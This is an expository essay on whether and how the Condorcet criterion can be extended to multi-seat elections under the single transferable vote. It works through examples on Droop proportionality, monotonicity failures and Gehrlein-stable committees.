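# Extending the Condorcet criterion to elections with several winners under the single transferable vote

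## Ranked ballots, Condorcet winners and the single transferable vote

The single transferable vote (STV) fills several seats in one election. Voters rank the candidates in order of preference, and the count distributes the seats so that groups of voters win representation roughly in proportion to their numbers. Ireland uses STV to elect the Dáil, Australia its Senate and Scotland its local councils. The Condorcet criterion, named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), comes from elections with a single winner. It requires that a candidate win if a majority prefers that candidate to each rival in a head-to-head comparison.

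The Condorcet criterion has no agreed counterpart for elections with several seats. An STV election picks a committee, meaning any set of k candidates who could fill the k seats, and it isn't obvious what a committee should have to beat, or by how many votes. Schulze (2018), who sets out a widely used Condorcet method for one seat in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, remarks there that STV methods have no established criteria. Supporters of STV do insist on one condition, Droop proportionality, which guarantees seats to large enough blocs of like-minded voters.

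### Head-to-head counts

Here are 100 ballots for one seat, an example from Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 30 | C | B | A |

To compare A with B, ignore C and count the voters who place one above the other. The 25 and the 30 in the last row place B higher, so B beats A by 55 to 45. B also beats C by 55 to 45, on the strength of the top two rows, and A beats C by the same score. That makes B the Condorcet winner: the candidate who beats every rival head to head. No election can have two, since each would have to beat the other. (A voter who lists A and leaves B off the ballot counts as preferring A to B.)

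C loses both contests, because a majority ranks each of the other candidates above C. But C has 45 first preferences, more than anyone else, so C would win an election that counted only first preferences.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose six of the 25 BAC voters switch to BCA, and six of the 30 CBA voters switch to CAB. B still beats C by 55 to 45, but A now beats B by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 51 to 49. This is a majority cycle. It can arise even though every voter has a consistent ranking, because a different group of voters makes up each majority. According to Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, a cycle can be substantially more likely than a tie in large electorates with realistically diverse opinions.

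The Smith set handles such cases. It is the smallest non-empty set of candidates who each beat every candidate outside it head to head. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, enters the cyclic election, with 40 voters ranking D first, 60 ranking D last, and everyone keeping the same order for A, B and C. D loses to each of the others by 60 to 40, and the cycle among A, B and C remains. The Smith set is {A, B, C}, because in any smaller set some member would lose to a candidate outside it. D is not in the Smith set, even though D may well have the most first preferences of the four.

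For one seat, the Condorcet criterion requires a voting rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the Smith criterion requires it always to elect a member of the Smith set. The Smith criterion is stronger, because a Condorcet winner is always the only member of the Smith set. Schulze notes that it also implies that if more than half the voters rank every member of some group of candidates above everyone else, the winner must come from that group. Each member of the group beats every candidate outside it with the votes of that majority, so the Smith set lies inside the group.

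### The STV count, step by step

In an STV election with n voters and k seats, each voter has one vote, which can transfer from one candidate to another. The count goes as follows.

1. Fix a quota. The usual choice is the Droop quota, n/(k+1) votes. A candidate who holds more than this is sure of a seat, because k+1 candidates could not all hold more than n/(k+1) votes out of n.
2. Give each vote to the voter's first choice.
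3. Seat anyone above the quota. The excess over the quota, the surplus, passes to the next candidate on those voters' ballots who is still in the running.
4. If nobody is above the quota and seats remain, eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those votes on, at whatever value they still have.
5. Repeat until the seats are full. If only as many candidates remain as there are seats left, they take them.

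Woodall gives an example of a two-seat election with 300 voters that goes through every step of the count. The ballots are 30 AB, 90 AC, 59 BD, 51 CB and 70 D, so each voter ranked only one or two candidates. The quota is 300/3 = 100.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First preferences | 120 | 59 | 51 | 70 | A takes a seat, surplus 20 |
| After A's surplus moves | 100 | 64 | 66 | 70 | Nobody above 100; B drops out |
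| After B's votes move | 100 | – | 66 | 129 | D takes the second seat |

A has 120 votes and needs 100, so each of the 120 ballots transfers at one-sixth of its value. Thirty of them give B five votes, and the other 90 give C fifteen. When B is eliminated, the 59 BD ballots go to D. The five votes that B received from A list no further candidate, so they are "exhausted" and drop out of the count.

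B and C were two votes apart at the second stage, and that margin settled the election. Now suppose 24 more people vote, all for D. The quota rises to 108 and A's surplus shrinks to 12, of which C gets only nine votes and B gets three. C is now last, with 60 votes to B's 62, and is eliminated. C's 51 original votes transfer to B, who reaches 113 and takes the seat. D loses the seat despite gaining 24 first preferences. The order of elimination matters a great deal in STV, and small shifts in votes can reverse it.

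Versions of STV differ in how they transfer an elected candidate's surplus votes. Gregory's method, from about 1880, transfers an equal fraction of each ballot in the relevant pile. Meek's (1969) has each elected candidate keep the same fraction of every vote they receive at any stage, and Warren's takes the same amount of a vote from each of an elected candidate's supporters. Tideman (1995), in *The Single Transferable Vote*, counted one set of 80 ballots for three seats under all three methods, and the third seat went to a different candidate each time.

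### Why the quota is n/(k+1)

Thomas Hare, the London barrister who made STV famous in the 1850s, used a larger quota: n/k, the number of voters per seat. In 1868 another London barrister, H. R. Droop, proposed dividing by k+1 instead. Tideman shows the difference with 100 voters and three seats. Two Democrats, D and E, face two Republicans, R and S:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 24 | D E R S |
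| 23 | E D S R |
| 32 | R S D E |
| 21 | S R E D |

Of the 100 voters, 53 rank both Republicans, R and S, above both Democrats, D and E. There are three seats, and the Hare quota, rounded down to a whole number, is 33. No candidate has that many first preferences, so S, who has the fewest with 21, drops out. Those votes go to R, who reaches 53 votes, 20 more than the quota, but no Republican is left to receive the surplus. D and E take the other two seats, so 47 per cent of the voters get two of the three seats.

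The Droop quota, in whole votes, is 26. R is elected immediately with 32 votes, and the surplus of six goes to S, who is elected with 27. The Republicans win two seats and the Democrats one. The lower quota helps S because R's surplus is transferred before S would otherwise be eliminated.

Tideman reports the objection that, under Droop's quota, k groups of equal size each get a representative while another group of the same size may get none. He answers that the same thing happens in any one-seat election, where barely more than half the votes suffice and the rest elect nobody. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017) gives similar reasons for Droop's quota. With one seat it leads to the majority's favourite, and with several it ensures that a slight majority of voters gets a slight majority of seats.

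Rounding the quota can spoil this. In another of Tideman's examples, 80 voters fill seven seats, and 41 of them rank four Republicans above four Democrats while 39 do the reverse. The Republicans have 11, 11, 11 and 8 first preferences, and the Democrats have 10, 10, 10 and 9. Droop's rounded quota is 11, so three Republicans are elected with no surplus, the fourth is eliminated, and the Democrats win four seats with fewer votes. With the exact quota of 80/8 = 10, each of the three leading Republicans has a surplus of one vote. These three votes go to the fourth Republican, whose total of 11 is enough to win a seat. For this reason theorists often keep the fraction and require strictly more than n/(k+1) votes, and the guarantee below uses this form of the Droop quota.

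### Solid coalitions and Droop proportionality

The Republicans in these examples are a solid coalition, meaning a group of voters who all rank every candidate in some set above every candidate outside it. Each voter may rank the candidates within the set in any order. The voters don't need to share a party or coordinate, because the definition depends only on their ballots.

Droop proportionality is a guarantee to such groups. If a solid coalition has more than x Droop quotas of voters, and the set it supports has at least x candidates, then at least x of those candidates must win seats. In the 100-voter example, the quota is 25 and the 53 Republican voters have more than two quotas, so both R and S must win. The philosopher Michael Dummett formulated the property in 1984, and much of the literature calls it "proportionality for solid coalitions". *Thresholds quantifying proportionality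 criteria for election methods* (2018) distinguishes two versions under that name, Tideman's with a threshold of x/k of the votes and Woodall's with x/(k+1). In the example, Tideman's version guarantees two seats only to a coalition with two-thirds of the votes, so it allows the result with one Republican and two Democrats, while Woodall's does not.

*Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (Delemazure and Peters, 2024) proves that STV satisfies the Droop version. The proof treats each vote as one unit of money and a seat as costing exactly one quota, q = n/(k+1). Suppose a solid coalition with more than xq units supports a set T of at least x candidates, and the count runs until every candidate is either elected or eliminated. At any stage, let s be the number of candidates from T already elected and r the number still in the running. At the start, s + r is at least x.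 Electing a member of T moves one candidate from r to s, so only eliminating a member of T lowers the sum. The remaining step is to show that this cannot happen when s + r is exactly x.

Suppose s + r equals x and a member of T is about to be eliminated. That member is still in the running, so no ballot from the coalition has yet passed to anyone outside T. The coalition has therefore used at most sq votes to fill seats and has more than xq − sq = rq votes left. The r remaining members of T hold all of these votes, so at least one of them holds more than q. The rules then seat that candidate, and nobody is eliminated at this stage. So s + r never falls below x, and when r reaches zero, s is at least x.

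The proof does not depend on how the quota used to elect a candidate is divided among that candidate's supporters, or on which candidate is eliminated when nobody has a quota. Eliminating candidates by lot would still satisfy Droop proportionality, provided that everyone above the quota was always seated first. The criterion therefore gives no support to the usual practice of eliminating the candidate with the fewest votes.

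*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) proves a stronger version of this guarantee for STV with fractional transfers and the exact quota. Some of the coalition's voters may rank a few outsiders among or above their shared favourites, and each such outsider reduces the number of guaranteed seats by at most one. For example, a coalition with more than three quotas of voters, three shared favourites and one such outsider is still guaranteed two seats.

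Droop proportionality settles less in real elections than its standing might suggest. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) applied it to the ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections with more than one seat. In 294 of them (27.5 per cent), every possible committee satisfied the criterion. In 592 (55.3 per cent), it guaranteed one seat to one coalition, and in only 184 did more than one coalition have a claim. It never singled out one committee. Voters rarely form solid blocs of the necessary size, and most of the choice between committees depends on the details of the count.

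### A Condorcet winner with few first preferences

With one seat, STV becomes the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting. The quota is half the votes, and there are no surpluses to transfer, so the count consists only of eliminations. In the first table, A has 30 first preferences, B has 25 and C has 45. B is eliminated, all 25 of B's votes go to A, and A beats C by 55 to 45. But B was the Condorcet winner and would have beaten A by 55 to 45.

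Tideman describes a more extreme case in which a candidate is every voter's second choice. This candidate can beat every other candidate head to head but is eliminated first because no voter ranks them first.

Droop proportionality neither forbids nor requires this. On Woodall's ballots, 55 voters rank both A and B above C. They are a solid coalition of more than one quota, so the winner must be A or B. The elimination rule picks A. It removes B before C's ballots can transfer, so the 30 CBA voters' preference for B over A is never counted. As Morton notes, though, the alternative vote can never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, since the winner must beat someone in the last round. C therefore could not have won, despite having so many first preferences.

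Morton defends the result, arguing that the alternative vote is meant to balance comparisons between candidates against a mandate, which a candidate earns by being ranked high on enough ballots. In his view, a compromise candidate with little first-choice support has not earned one. This aim is coherent, but the difference between 25 and 30 first preferences is a small one on which to base a mandate.

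A stronger argument for STV is that adding a later preference can never hurt the candidates ranked above it, because STV uses that preference only once the fate of every earlier choice is settled. Condorcet methods do not guarantee this. If the 30 ABC voters rank only their first choice, B still beats A by 55 to 45 and A still beats C by 55 to 45, but B now loses to C by 25 to 45. This creates a cycle, which gives A a chance of winning. When those voters ranked B second, they made B the Condorcet winner and so prevented A from winning. Woodall reports that supporters of STV usually regard this protection as very important, and that Dummett thought it "quite unreasonable".

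With a single seat, Droop proportionality and the Condorcet criterion never conflict, so a rule can elect the Condorcet winner and keep the majority guarantee. Woodall observes that it is enough to find the Smith set and then run the alternative vote among its members only, although he considers it debatable whether this improves on the alternative vote. On his ballots this method elects B, who belongs to the pair that the solid majority of 55 supports.

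## Why the single transferable vote has one agreed fairness criterion

Schulze's remark that STV methods have no established criteria remains in the October 2026 text of his work, beside a mention of the "giant literature" on single-seat elections. Much later in the text, he writes that Droop proportionality now counts as both necessary and sufficient for a ranked-ballot method to qualify as STV. The two statements are compatible because Droop proportionality determines which methods count as STV, while theorists have not agreed on any test for choosing among them.

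There is good reason to agree on Droop proportionality, since no guarantee of its kind could be stronger. *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* measures proportionality by the share of the votes that a bloc needs to be sure of a given number of seats. If k+1 equal blocs each support a candidate of their own for k seats, one bloc gets nothing under any rule, so a share of exactly 1/(k+1) cannot guarantee a seat. Droop proportionality guarantees a seat to any solid coalition with a larger share. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* notes that every set of ballots allows some committee that meets these guarantees, so long as the threshold stays above n/(k+1), where n is the number of voters.

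The obvious candidate for a second criterion is the Condorcet criterion itself, applied unchanged: the Condorcet winner must have one of the seats.

### The Condorcet winner and the quota

Here are 100 ballots for two seats:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | A | C | B |
| 49 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

C beats both A and B by 51 to 49, so C is the Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet criterion requires that C win a seat. A and B each have 49 first preferences, which is more than the Droop quota of 33⅓, so Droop proportionality requires that they both win seats. There are only two seats, so no rule can satisfy both criteria.

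A candidate can win every head-to-head contest by a wide margin and still not get a seat. Suppose there are k seats, three or more, and the voters form k equal blocs. Each bloc has a different favourite, and all of them have the same second choice, D. Every favourite has n/k votes, which is above the quota, so the favourites take all the seats and D gets none. But D beats each favourite by k−1 blocs to one, which is nine to one when there are ten seats.

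With one seat there is no such conflict, because a coalition big enough to claim the seat is also a majority. With two seats, a third of the voters can claim one, but a group that size can be outvoted in every head-to-head contest. The comparison between A and C also counts voters who already have a representative. Of the 51 voters who rank C above A, 49 have B as their favourite, and B will win a seat anyway.

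One argument for seating C is that a council needs a member whom most voters accept, and everyone finds C acceptable. But seating C means leaving out A or B, and then 49 voters lose their favourite although they make up nearly one and a half quotas. Anyone who wants proportional representation will find that hard to accept.

In 1994 Woodall concluded from a similar election that the Condorcet criterion is undesirable when there are several seats. In his example, 36 per cent of voters rank A first and D second, 34 per cent rank B first and D second, and 30 per cent rank C first and D second. D has no first preferences but beats every rival by at least 64 to 36. With two seats, A and B each have more than a quota, so they must win. A year later Tideman wrote only that it is not clear whether the criterion is appropriate when more than one candidate is to win.

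The same ballots led Woodall to reject another attractive idea, that a candidate who wins a seat should never lose it when seats are added. He argues that D should clearly win if there is one seat, and A, B and C if there are three. The quota for three seats is a quarter of the votes, and A, B and C each have more than that. D is the best choice to represent everybody, but loses that advantage when each group can have its own representative.

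### Electing the Condorcet winner first

One might try to keep both principles by filling the seats one at a time. The rule would elect the Condorcet winner, reduce the weight of ballots from voters who now have a representative, and then look for the Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates using the reweighted ballots.

On the 49–49–2 ballots this fails at the first step, because C takes a seat, only one is left for A and B, and no later change in the weights can help. It can also fail when the first winner deserves the seat. Suppose there are two seats and 100 voters, of whom 34 list only A, 35 list B and then C, and 31 list only C. B beats A by 35 to 34 and C by 35 to 31, and has more than a quota of first preferences, so there is no objection to electing B first.

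Now halve the weight of the 35 ballots that elected B. They count for 17.5 votes, all of which go to C in the contest with A:

| Contest for the second seat | A | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's ballots count for half | 34 | 17.5 + 31 = 48.5 |
| B's ballots pay a full quota | 34 | 1⅔ + 31 = 32⅔ |

C wins the second seat, and A's 34 voters get nothing although they exceed the quota of 33⅓. This happens because electing B uses up only 17.5 votes, little more than half a quota, and the rest of B's votes go to C. Together the B and C voters number 66, just short of two quotas, yet they take both seats. Under STV, electing B uses up a full quota, so B's voters have only 1⅔ votes left to transfer to C, and A wins.

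The general idea still fails if electing a candidate uses up a full quota of votes. In the first election only two voters rank C first, so the rest of C's quota would have to come from people who ranked C second, whose votes entitle A and B to their seats.

Party lists face the same difficulty, because a party ranks its candidates before it knows how many seats it will win. Schulze prefers to build the list from the top, filling first place as if there were one seat and then adding, at each step, the candidate who fits best with those already chosen. On Woodall's ballots, D would head the list, so if the party won two seats, A or B would miss out despite having more than a quota. That may be acceptable for a list, since the person at the top might be the only one elected, but this reason does not apply when the number of seats is known in advance.

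### No recipe for test elections

Schulze blames the state of the theory partly on the lack of a tool that exists for single-seat elections. McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of head-to-head results can come from some set of ballots, and the proof shows how to construct them. To make X beat Y, theorists add two voters. One ranks X first, Y second and everybody else after them in some order. The other ranks everybody else first, in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. The two voters agree that X is better than Y and disagree about every other pair, so X gains a margin of two over Y and no other margin changes.

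Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern. For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the recipe gives ABC and CAB for the first result, BCA and ABC for the second, and CAB and BCA for the third. With these six ballots, each candidate wins one contest by four to two and loses the other by the same score. A theorist testing a one-seat rule can therefore draw a diagram of wins and losses and know that an election with those results exists.

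Schulze reports that nothing similar is available for several seats. The trick with paired voters relies on the ballots ABC and CBA cancelling out in head-to-head contests. In an STV count for two seats, they give A and C a first preference each and B none, which makes B more likely to lose. Because opposite ballots still affect the count, there is no obvious way to alter one result without changing others.

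The number of contests also grows. With ten candidates and four seats, there are 252 possible contests in which five candidates compete and exactly one loses, and a single ballot can affect all of them. Schulze says that authors therefore usually illustrate STV methods with large sets of real ballots. His own main example, from a collection that Tideman assembled, has 460 voters.

Conjectures are harder to refute without a recipe. When Tideman proposed a form of STV that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one seat, he suspected that raising a winner on a ballot could never hurt that winner, but had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Woodall considered only single-seat elections in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (1996) and *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (1997), citing the difficulty of the general problem in the second paper.

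This explains slow progress better than it explains disagreement. People can build small elections with several seats by hand. The 49–49–2 example, which shows the clash between the Condorcet criterion and Droop proportionality, took three kinds of ballot and no special method.

### Monotonicity failures

Tideman describes STV as an evolving family of counting procedures. Its supporters tend to defend it step by step, arguing that each transfer does what the voter would have wanted. Woodall objected that sensible steps do not guarantee sensible results. The best-known example is that STV can fail monotonicity, the requirement that a winner should still win after moving up on some ballots while the other candidates stay in the same order.

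STV violates this criterion, as *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) shows with an invented two-seat election. The election has 501 voters and a quota of 168 whole votes.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: first preferences | 135 | 143 | 109 | 114 | C drops out |
| After C's votes move | 192 | 155 | – | 154 | A takes a seat |
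| After A's surplus moves | 168 | 162.5 | – | 163.4 | B drops out; D takes the second seat |
| Changed: first preferences | 141 | 143 | 109 | 108 | D drops out |
| After D's votes move | 143 | 202 | 156 | – | B takes a seat |
| After B's surplus moves | 151.6 | 168 | 171.5 | – | C takes the second seat |

The only difference between the two counts is that six voters who had ranked D, A, C now rank A, D, C. A gains six first preferences and loses the seat. In the original count A was relying on C's elimination, because 57 of C's 109 voters had A as their second choice. The six votes that A gained came from D, which left D one vote behind C. D dropped out instead, and most of D's ballots went to B and C. (D loses a seat as well, so these six voters lose both of the candidates they had helped to elect.)

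McCune and Graham-Squire looked for four kinds of anomaly in the ballots of 1,079 Scottish council elections, 1,049 of which filled more than one seat. They found at least one anomaly in 62 of the elections, or 5.7 per cent.

| Anomaly | Elections |
| --- | --- |
| A winner would lose after moving up on some ballots | 23 |
| A loser would win after moving down on some ballots | 17 |
| A loser would win if some voters who prefer that candidate to a winner had stayed at home | 39 |
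| A candidate would win with fewer seats available but loses with more | 9 |

Some elections had more than one anomaly. In Shetland's seventh ward in 2017, a single ballot was enough to cause one. The voter ranked Campbell first, Valente second and Westlake last, but Westlake won a seat and Valente did not. Campbell met the quota of 299 votes exactly, so without this ballot Campbell would have missed election at the first stage and stayed in the count to collect other winners' surplus votes. Those votes would then have transferred differently, and Valente would have beaten Westlake by about a tenth of a vote.

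McCune and Graham-Squire think their search found nearly all the anomalies of the first three kinds, but it could not prove that none remained. Close contests are more vulnerable. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an estimate that just over half of one-seat elections would have an upward anomaly if the three leading candidates were almost level. Woodall's argument about D implies that a proportional method sometimes ought to drop a candidate when the number of seats rises, so the nine elections with the fourth kind of anomaly are not necessarily evidence against STV.

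A failure rate of a few per cent may matter little in practice, but monotonicity still cannot serve as a second fairness criterion for STV, because STV does not satisfy it. Changing STV to satisfy it would mean giving up another property. Woodall proved in 1997 that no rule can combine monotonicity with the majority guarantee and both of STV's protections for later preferences, under which adding a lower choice to a ballot neither helps nor harms the candidates already on it. His proof assumes only that the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, depends only on the proportions of the ballots, and rarely produces ties. The proof is for one seat, but it also applies to rules for any number of seats, since they must work for one.

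Replacing STV's protections with the Condorcet criterion has drawbacks too. Woodall proves that every Condorcet rule violates a strict version of monotonicity, in which raising a candidate on some ballots must not harm that candidate, even if those voters also rearrange the others. The proof uses ballots in the proportions 3 ABC, 3 BCA, 3 CAB, 2 ACB, 2 BAC and 2 CBA. These are symmetric among the three candidates, so the proof multiplies them by a thousand and changes a few ballots until the rule picks a winner, say A. The 2,000 BAC voters then move A to first place, half of them voting ABC and half ACB. C now beats both rivals by roughly 8,000 to 7,000, so every Condorcet rule must elect C, and A loses despite gaining 2,000 first preferences. This does not violate basic monotonicity, because some of those voters also moved C above B.

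### Other properties for several seats

Woodall listed many criteria for multi-seat elections in 1994. He worded most of them to apply to any number of seats, then argued that several should not apply.

One of these concerns clones, candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. When there is one seat, it seems fair that replacing a candidate with two clones should not hurt anyone else. But suppose there are two seats and only two candidates, X with 70 votes and Y with 30, so both win. If clones X and X′ replace X, and 35 voters rank each of them first, each has more than the quota of 33⅓. Under Droop proportionality both clones must then win, and Y loses. This is fair, because 70 per cent of the voters supported X but had only one candidate to elect before the change.

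Another criterion, which seems even harder to doubt, is that removing ballots that rank a candidate last should not harm that candidate. Woodall's counterexample has two seats and 627 voters: 207 AC, 198 BD, 12 BDAC, 105 CD and 105 DC. The quota is 209. B has 210 votes and must win, and so must either C or D, because 210 voters rank those two above everyone else. Woodall would choose C, since A's voters are left without a representative and their second choice is C.

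Without the 12 BDAC ballots, the quota is 205, and A has more than a quota but B doesn't. B's voters now need a representative, and their second choice is D. Woodall therefore thinks C should lose the seat, even though the removed ballots all ranked C last. STV does the opposite in both cases, electing B and D from the first set of ballots and A and C from the second. Both times, the first winner's tiny surplus decides whether C or D is eliminated, and the votes of the large losing group never transfer to either of them. Droop proportionality allows all of these results, so it can't be used to choose between them.

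Short ballots raise a different problem. Many voters rank only a few candidates, and in the Scottish elections for four seats the average ballot listed 3.3 names. A natural criterion is that blank spaces should mean indifference, so replacing a short ballot with equal shares of all its possible completions should not change the result. STV satisfies this criterion with one seat but may fail it with two. In Woodall's two-seat example, the ballots are 60 A, 60 AB, 14 B and 46 C, and the quota is 60. A wins a seat with 60 surplus votes, and B takes the second seat under both versions of STV that Woodall considers. But if the 60 ballots that list only A count as half ABC and half ACB, 45 of the surplus votes go to B and 15 to C, and C beats B by 61 to 59.

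Woodall argues against the criterion using an example from David Hill, a statistician who worked on STV. Sixty voters elect A and B to two seats. Then a third seat is added, and 180 more people vote, all for E only. Presumably E should win the third seat, and A and B should keep theirs. But if each E ballot is treated as indifferent among the other candidates, E's surplus of 120 votes adds 30 to each of the four others, and C replaces B. The new voters expressed no opinion about B and C, yet their votes decide between them. On this view, it is better to reduce the quota when ballots run out of listed candidates, as Meek's version of STV does.

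*The Expanding Approvals Rule* extends proportionality to ballots that rank some candidates equal. A group supports a set of candidates if each voter in the group ranks every member of the set at least as high as every candidate outside it. If the group has enough votes for x seats and the set has s candidates, where s is at least x, the committee must contain at least x candidates, each ranked by some voter in the group at least as high as that voter's s-th choice. When ballots have no ties, this requirement is the same as the usual criterion.

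When voters may rank candidates equally, the criterion can require very little. Suppose there are four voters, two seats and a quota of two votes. The first voter ranks ten candidates, A to J, equally, and the second ranks them strictly from A down to J. These two voters make up a quota and together support the set {A}. Electing J satisfies the criterion because the first voter likes J as much as anyone, even though J is the second voter's last choice. Checking whether a committee satisfies this general version is also computationally hard, whereas the version without ties is easy to check.

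The same work defines monotonicity at several strengths. In the strictest version, a winner who moves up on one ballot must remain a winner. A weaker version requires this only if the winner does not pass another winner on the way up. Another requires only that at least one of the previous winners keeps a seat. STV fails them all, even with one seat. The expanding approvals rule first counts each voter as approving only their top choice, then their top two, and so on, and seats a candidate when enough voters approve. It satisfies proportionality and does better than STV on monotonicity. This shows that a more monotonic rule can still be proportional, a question Woodall called a major unsolved problem in 1997. However, the rule gives up STV's guarantee that later preferences never harm earlier ones, since a voter can help their second choice win a seat before their first choice has been elected.

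### What counts as STV

Schulze's remark is correct if an "established" criterion is one that disqualifies any method failing it, but plainly wrong if the word only means that somebody has defined the criterion and proved results about it. Woodall treats Droop proportionality as established in the first sense. He calls it a "sine qua non" for a fair rule and assumes that no member of the Electoral Reform Society, the main British body campaigning for STV, would be satisfied with less. No other criterion disqualifies methods in this way, because each one excludes STV itself, conflicts with Droop proportionality, or has supporters who cannot persuade everyone else.

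The newer proposals that extend the Condorcet idea are not generally accepted. Schulze's criteria concern candidates who win every contest among k+1 candidates, and local stability requires that no group larger than a quota prefers one outsider to every member of the committee. The 2026 work on almost-solid coalitions has a better claim to general acceptance, because it strengthens the guarantee that everyone already wants, and STV still satisfies the stronger version. But it protects only coalitions of nearly like-minded voters, so it does not address a compromise candidate such as C.

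*The Expanding Approvals Rule* proves that STV can fail even the agreed criterion if only whole votes can be transferred. For example, ten voters fill seven seats from eight candidates. Six voters rank the same four candidates first, in the same order, and the other four voters each have a different favourite among the remaining candidates. A quota is between 1.25 and 1.43 votes, so the six voters have enough votes to elect all four of their candidates. But if filling a seat must use up a whole number of votes, it uses at least two. The first three candidates use up all six votes, leaving none for the fourth, who is eliminated. This hardly matters in a large election, because rounding adds at most one vote to the number used for each seat.

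Conversely, a system proposed as a replacement for STV can count as STV by Schulze's test. Michael Dummett, a severe critic of STV, devised the Quota Borda System, which has no transfers or eliminations. It gives solid coalitions the seats they are entitled to, but uses points for each place on the ballot to decide which of their candidates fill those seats, and awards any remaining seats by points as well. Woodall would call this a "quota-preferential system", or an STV-lookalike, but it meets Schulze's test for STV.

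## Gehrlein's committees: every winner beats every loser

The unmodified Condorcet criterion protects one candidate and places no condition on who takes the other seats. Gehrlein (1985), in *The Condorcet Criterion and Committee Selection*, extended the criterion to every winner by requiring each committee member to beat each candidate left out. Ratliff proposed a similar definition in 2003. Members need not beat one another, so a committee of k out of m candidates has to win k(m − k) pairwise contests.

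Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, distinguish two versions of Gehrlein's condition. A committee is strongly Gehrlein-stable if every member beats every non-member, and weakly Gehrlein-stable if every member beats or ties with every non-member. The versions differ only when there are ties, which cannot happen if an odd number of voters rank all the candidates.

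With one seat, {A} is strongly stable exactly when A beats every other candidate, so the strong version gives the ordinary Condorcet winner. With more seats, each member of a strongly stable committee would be the Condorcet winner if the other members withdrew. In the 49–49–2 election of the previous section, the stable committee for two seats is {A, C}, because A also beats B by 51 to 49. B is not elected, despite having more than a quota of first preferences.

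A Condorcet winner left off a committee would beat all its members, so every Gehrlein-stable committee includes the Condorcet winner if there is one. Gehrlein stability therefore conflicts with Droop proportionality in every election where the Condorcet criterion does.

### Layers of candidates

Aziz and colleagues show which committees can be strongly stable. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever X beats or ties with Y, and put two candidates in the same group if arrows lead from each to the other, perhaps through other candidates. Candidates in different groups never tie, because a tie would give arrows in both directions. Between any two groups, one wins every contest, since a single result the other way would join them. The groups therefore form layers, and every candidate beats everyone in the layers below.

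A strongly stable committee cannot split a layer. Suppose it includes Y but not X, and a path of arrows leads from X to Y. Some arrow on that path must go from a non-member to a member, which means the non-member beats or ties with the member, and strong stability forbids this. So the only possible committees are the top layer, the top two layers together, and so on. A strongly stable committee of size k exists only if some number of top layers together contain exactly k candidates, and there is never more than one of a given size.

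The top layer is the Smith set. If there are no cycles or ties, each layer contains one candidate, so the layers form a ranking, and the stable committee for k seats is the top k candidates. A cycle leaves gaps, as in this election with three voters from Kamwa (2017), in *On Stable Rules for Selecting Committees*:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
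| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

B beats D, D beats C and C beats B, each by two votes to one. All three also beat A by two votes to one. The top layer is {B, C, D} and the bottom layer is {A}.

| Seats | Stable committee | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Every candidate loses to somebody |
| 2 | None | Any two of B, C and D include one who loses to the third, and A loses to everyone |
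| 3 | {B, C, D} | All three beat A |

Droop proportionality rules out the Gehrlein committee that does exist. With three seats, the quota is a quarter of the votes. A, B and D each have a third of the first preferences, so all three must win and C, who has none, must lose.

When there are ties, the related Schwartz set also matters. It combines all the smallest groups whose members never lose to an outsider. Aziz and colleagues associate the Smith set with weak stability and the Schwartz set with strong stability, but by their own definitions it should be the other way round. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates ABC and another ranks them CAB. A beats B by two votes to nil, and C ties with both. The Smith set contains all three candidates, because no smaller group beats everyone outside it. The Schwartz set is {A, C}, since nobody beats A or C. It is weakly stable but not strongly stable,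 because C only ties with B.

Gehrlein used simulated elections to estimate how often a stable committee exists. Kamwa reports that with four candidates the chance was 73.6 per cent for two seats and 82.4 per cent for three. With seven candidates it fell to 35 per cent for three seats and 31.2 per cent for four. We can infer little about real electorates from these figures, because real voters' opinions are far from random.

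Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026), in *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences*, study voters who agree on the left-to-right order of the candidates and like candidates less the further they are from their favourite on either side. If the number of voters is odd, there are no cycles. The median voter's favourite beats every other candidate. Once that candidate is removed, the new median favourite beats everyone left, and so on. So a stable committee exists for any number of seats, and its members always stand next to each other on the line.

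### A majority can take every seat

Aziz and colleagues give an example with 1,000 voters, 20 candidates and ten seats. Of the voters, 501 rank the candidates from c1 to c20, and the other 499 rank them in reverse. Each of c1 to c10 beats each of c11 to c20 by 501 to 499, so c1 to c10 form the only stable committee. The 499 voters get none of their ten favourite candidates.

Droop proportionality also allows only one committee here, but a different one. The quota is 1000/11, or about 91 votes. Both groups have between five and six quotas, so each group's five favourites must be elected. The council is therefore c1 to c5 and c16 to c20. Gehrlein's committee is also sensitive to small changes, since all ten seats would change hands if two voters moved from the larger group to the smaller.

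The electorate doesn't have to be split in two for the result to be lopsided. Calver and colleagues use this election with 61 voters, in which the candidates stand in alphabetical order from left to right:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | B A C D E |
| 10 | C B A D E |
| 11 | C D E B A |
| 20 | D E C B A |

C beats everyone by 41 to 20, and D and E both beat B by 31 to 30. With three seats, the stable committee is {C, D, E}. Nobody ranks E first, while B has 20 first preferences and the quota is 15¼. STV would elect B, C and D, who all start above the quota.

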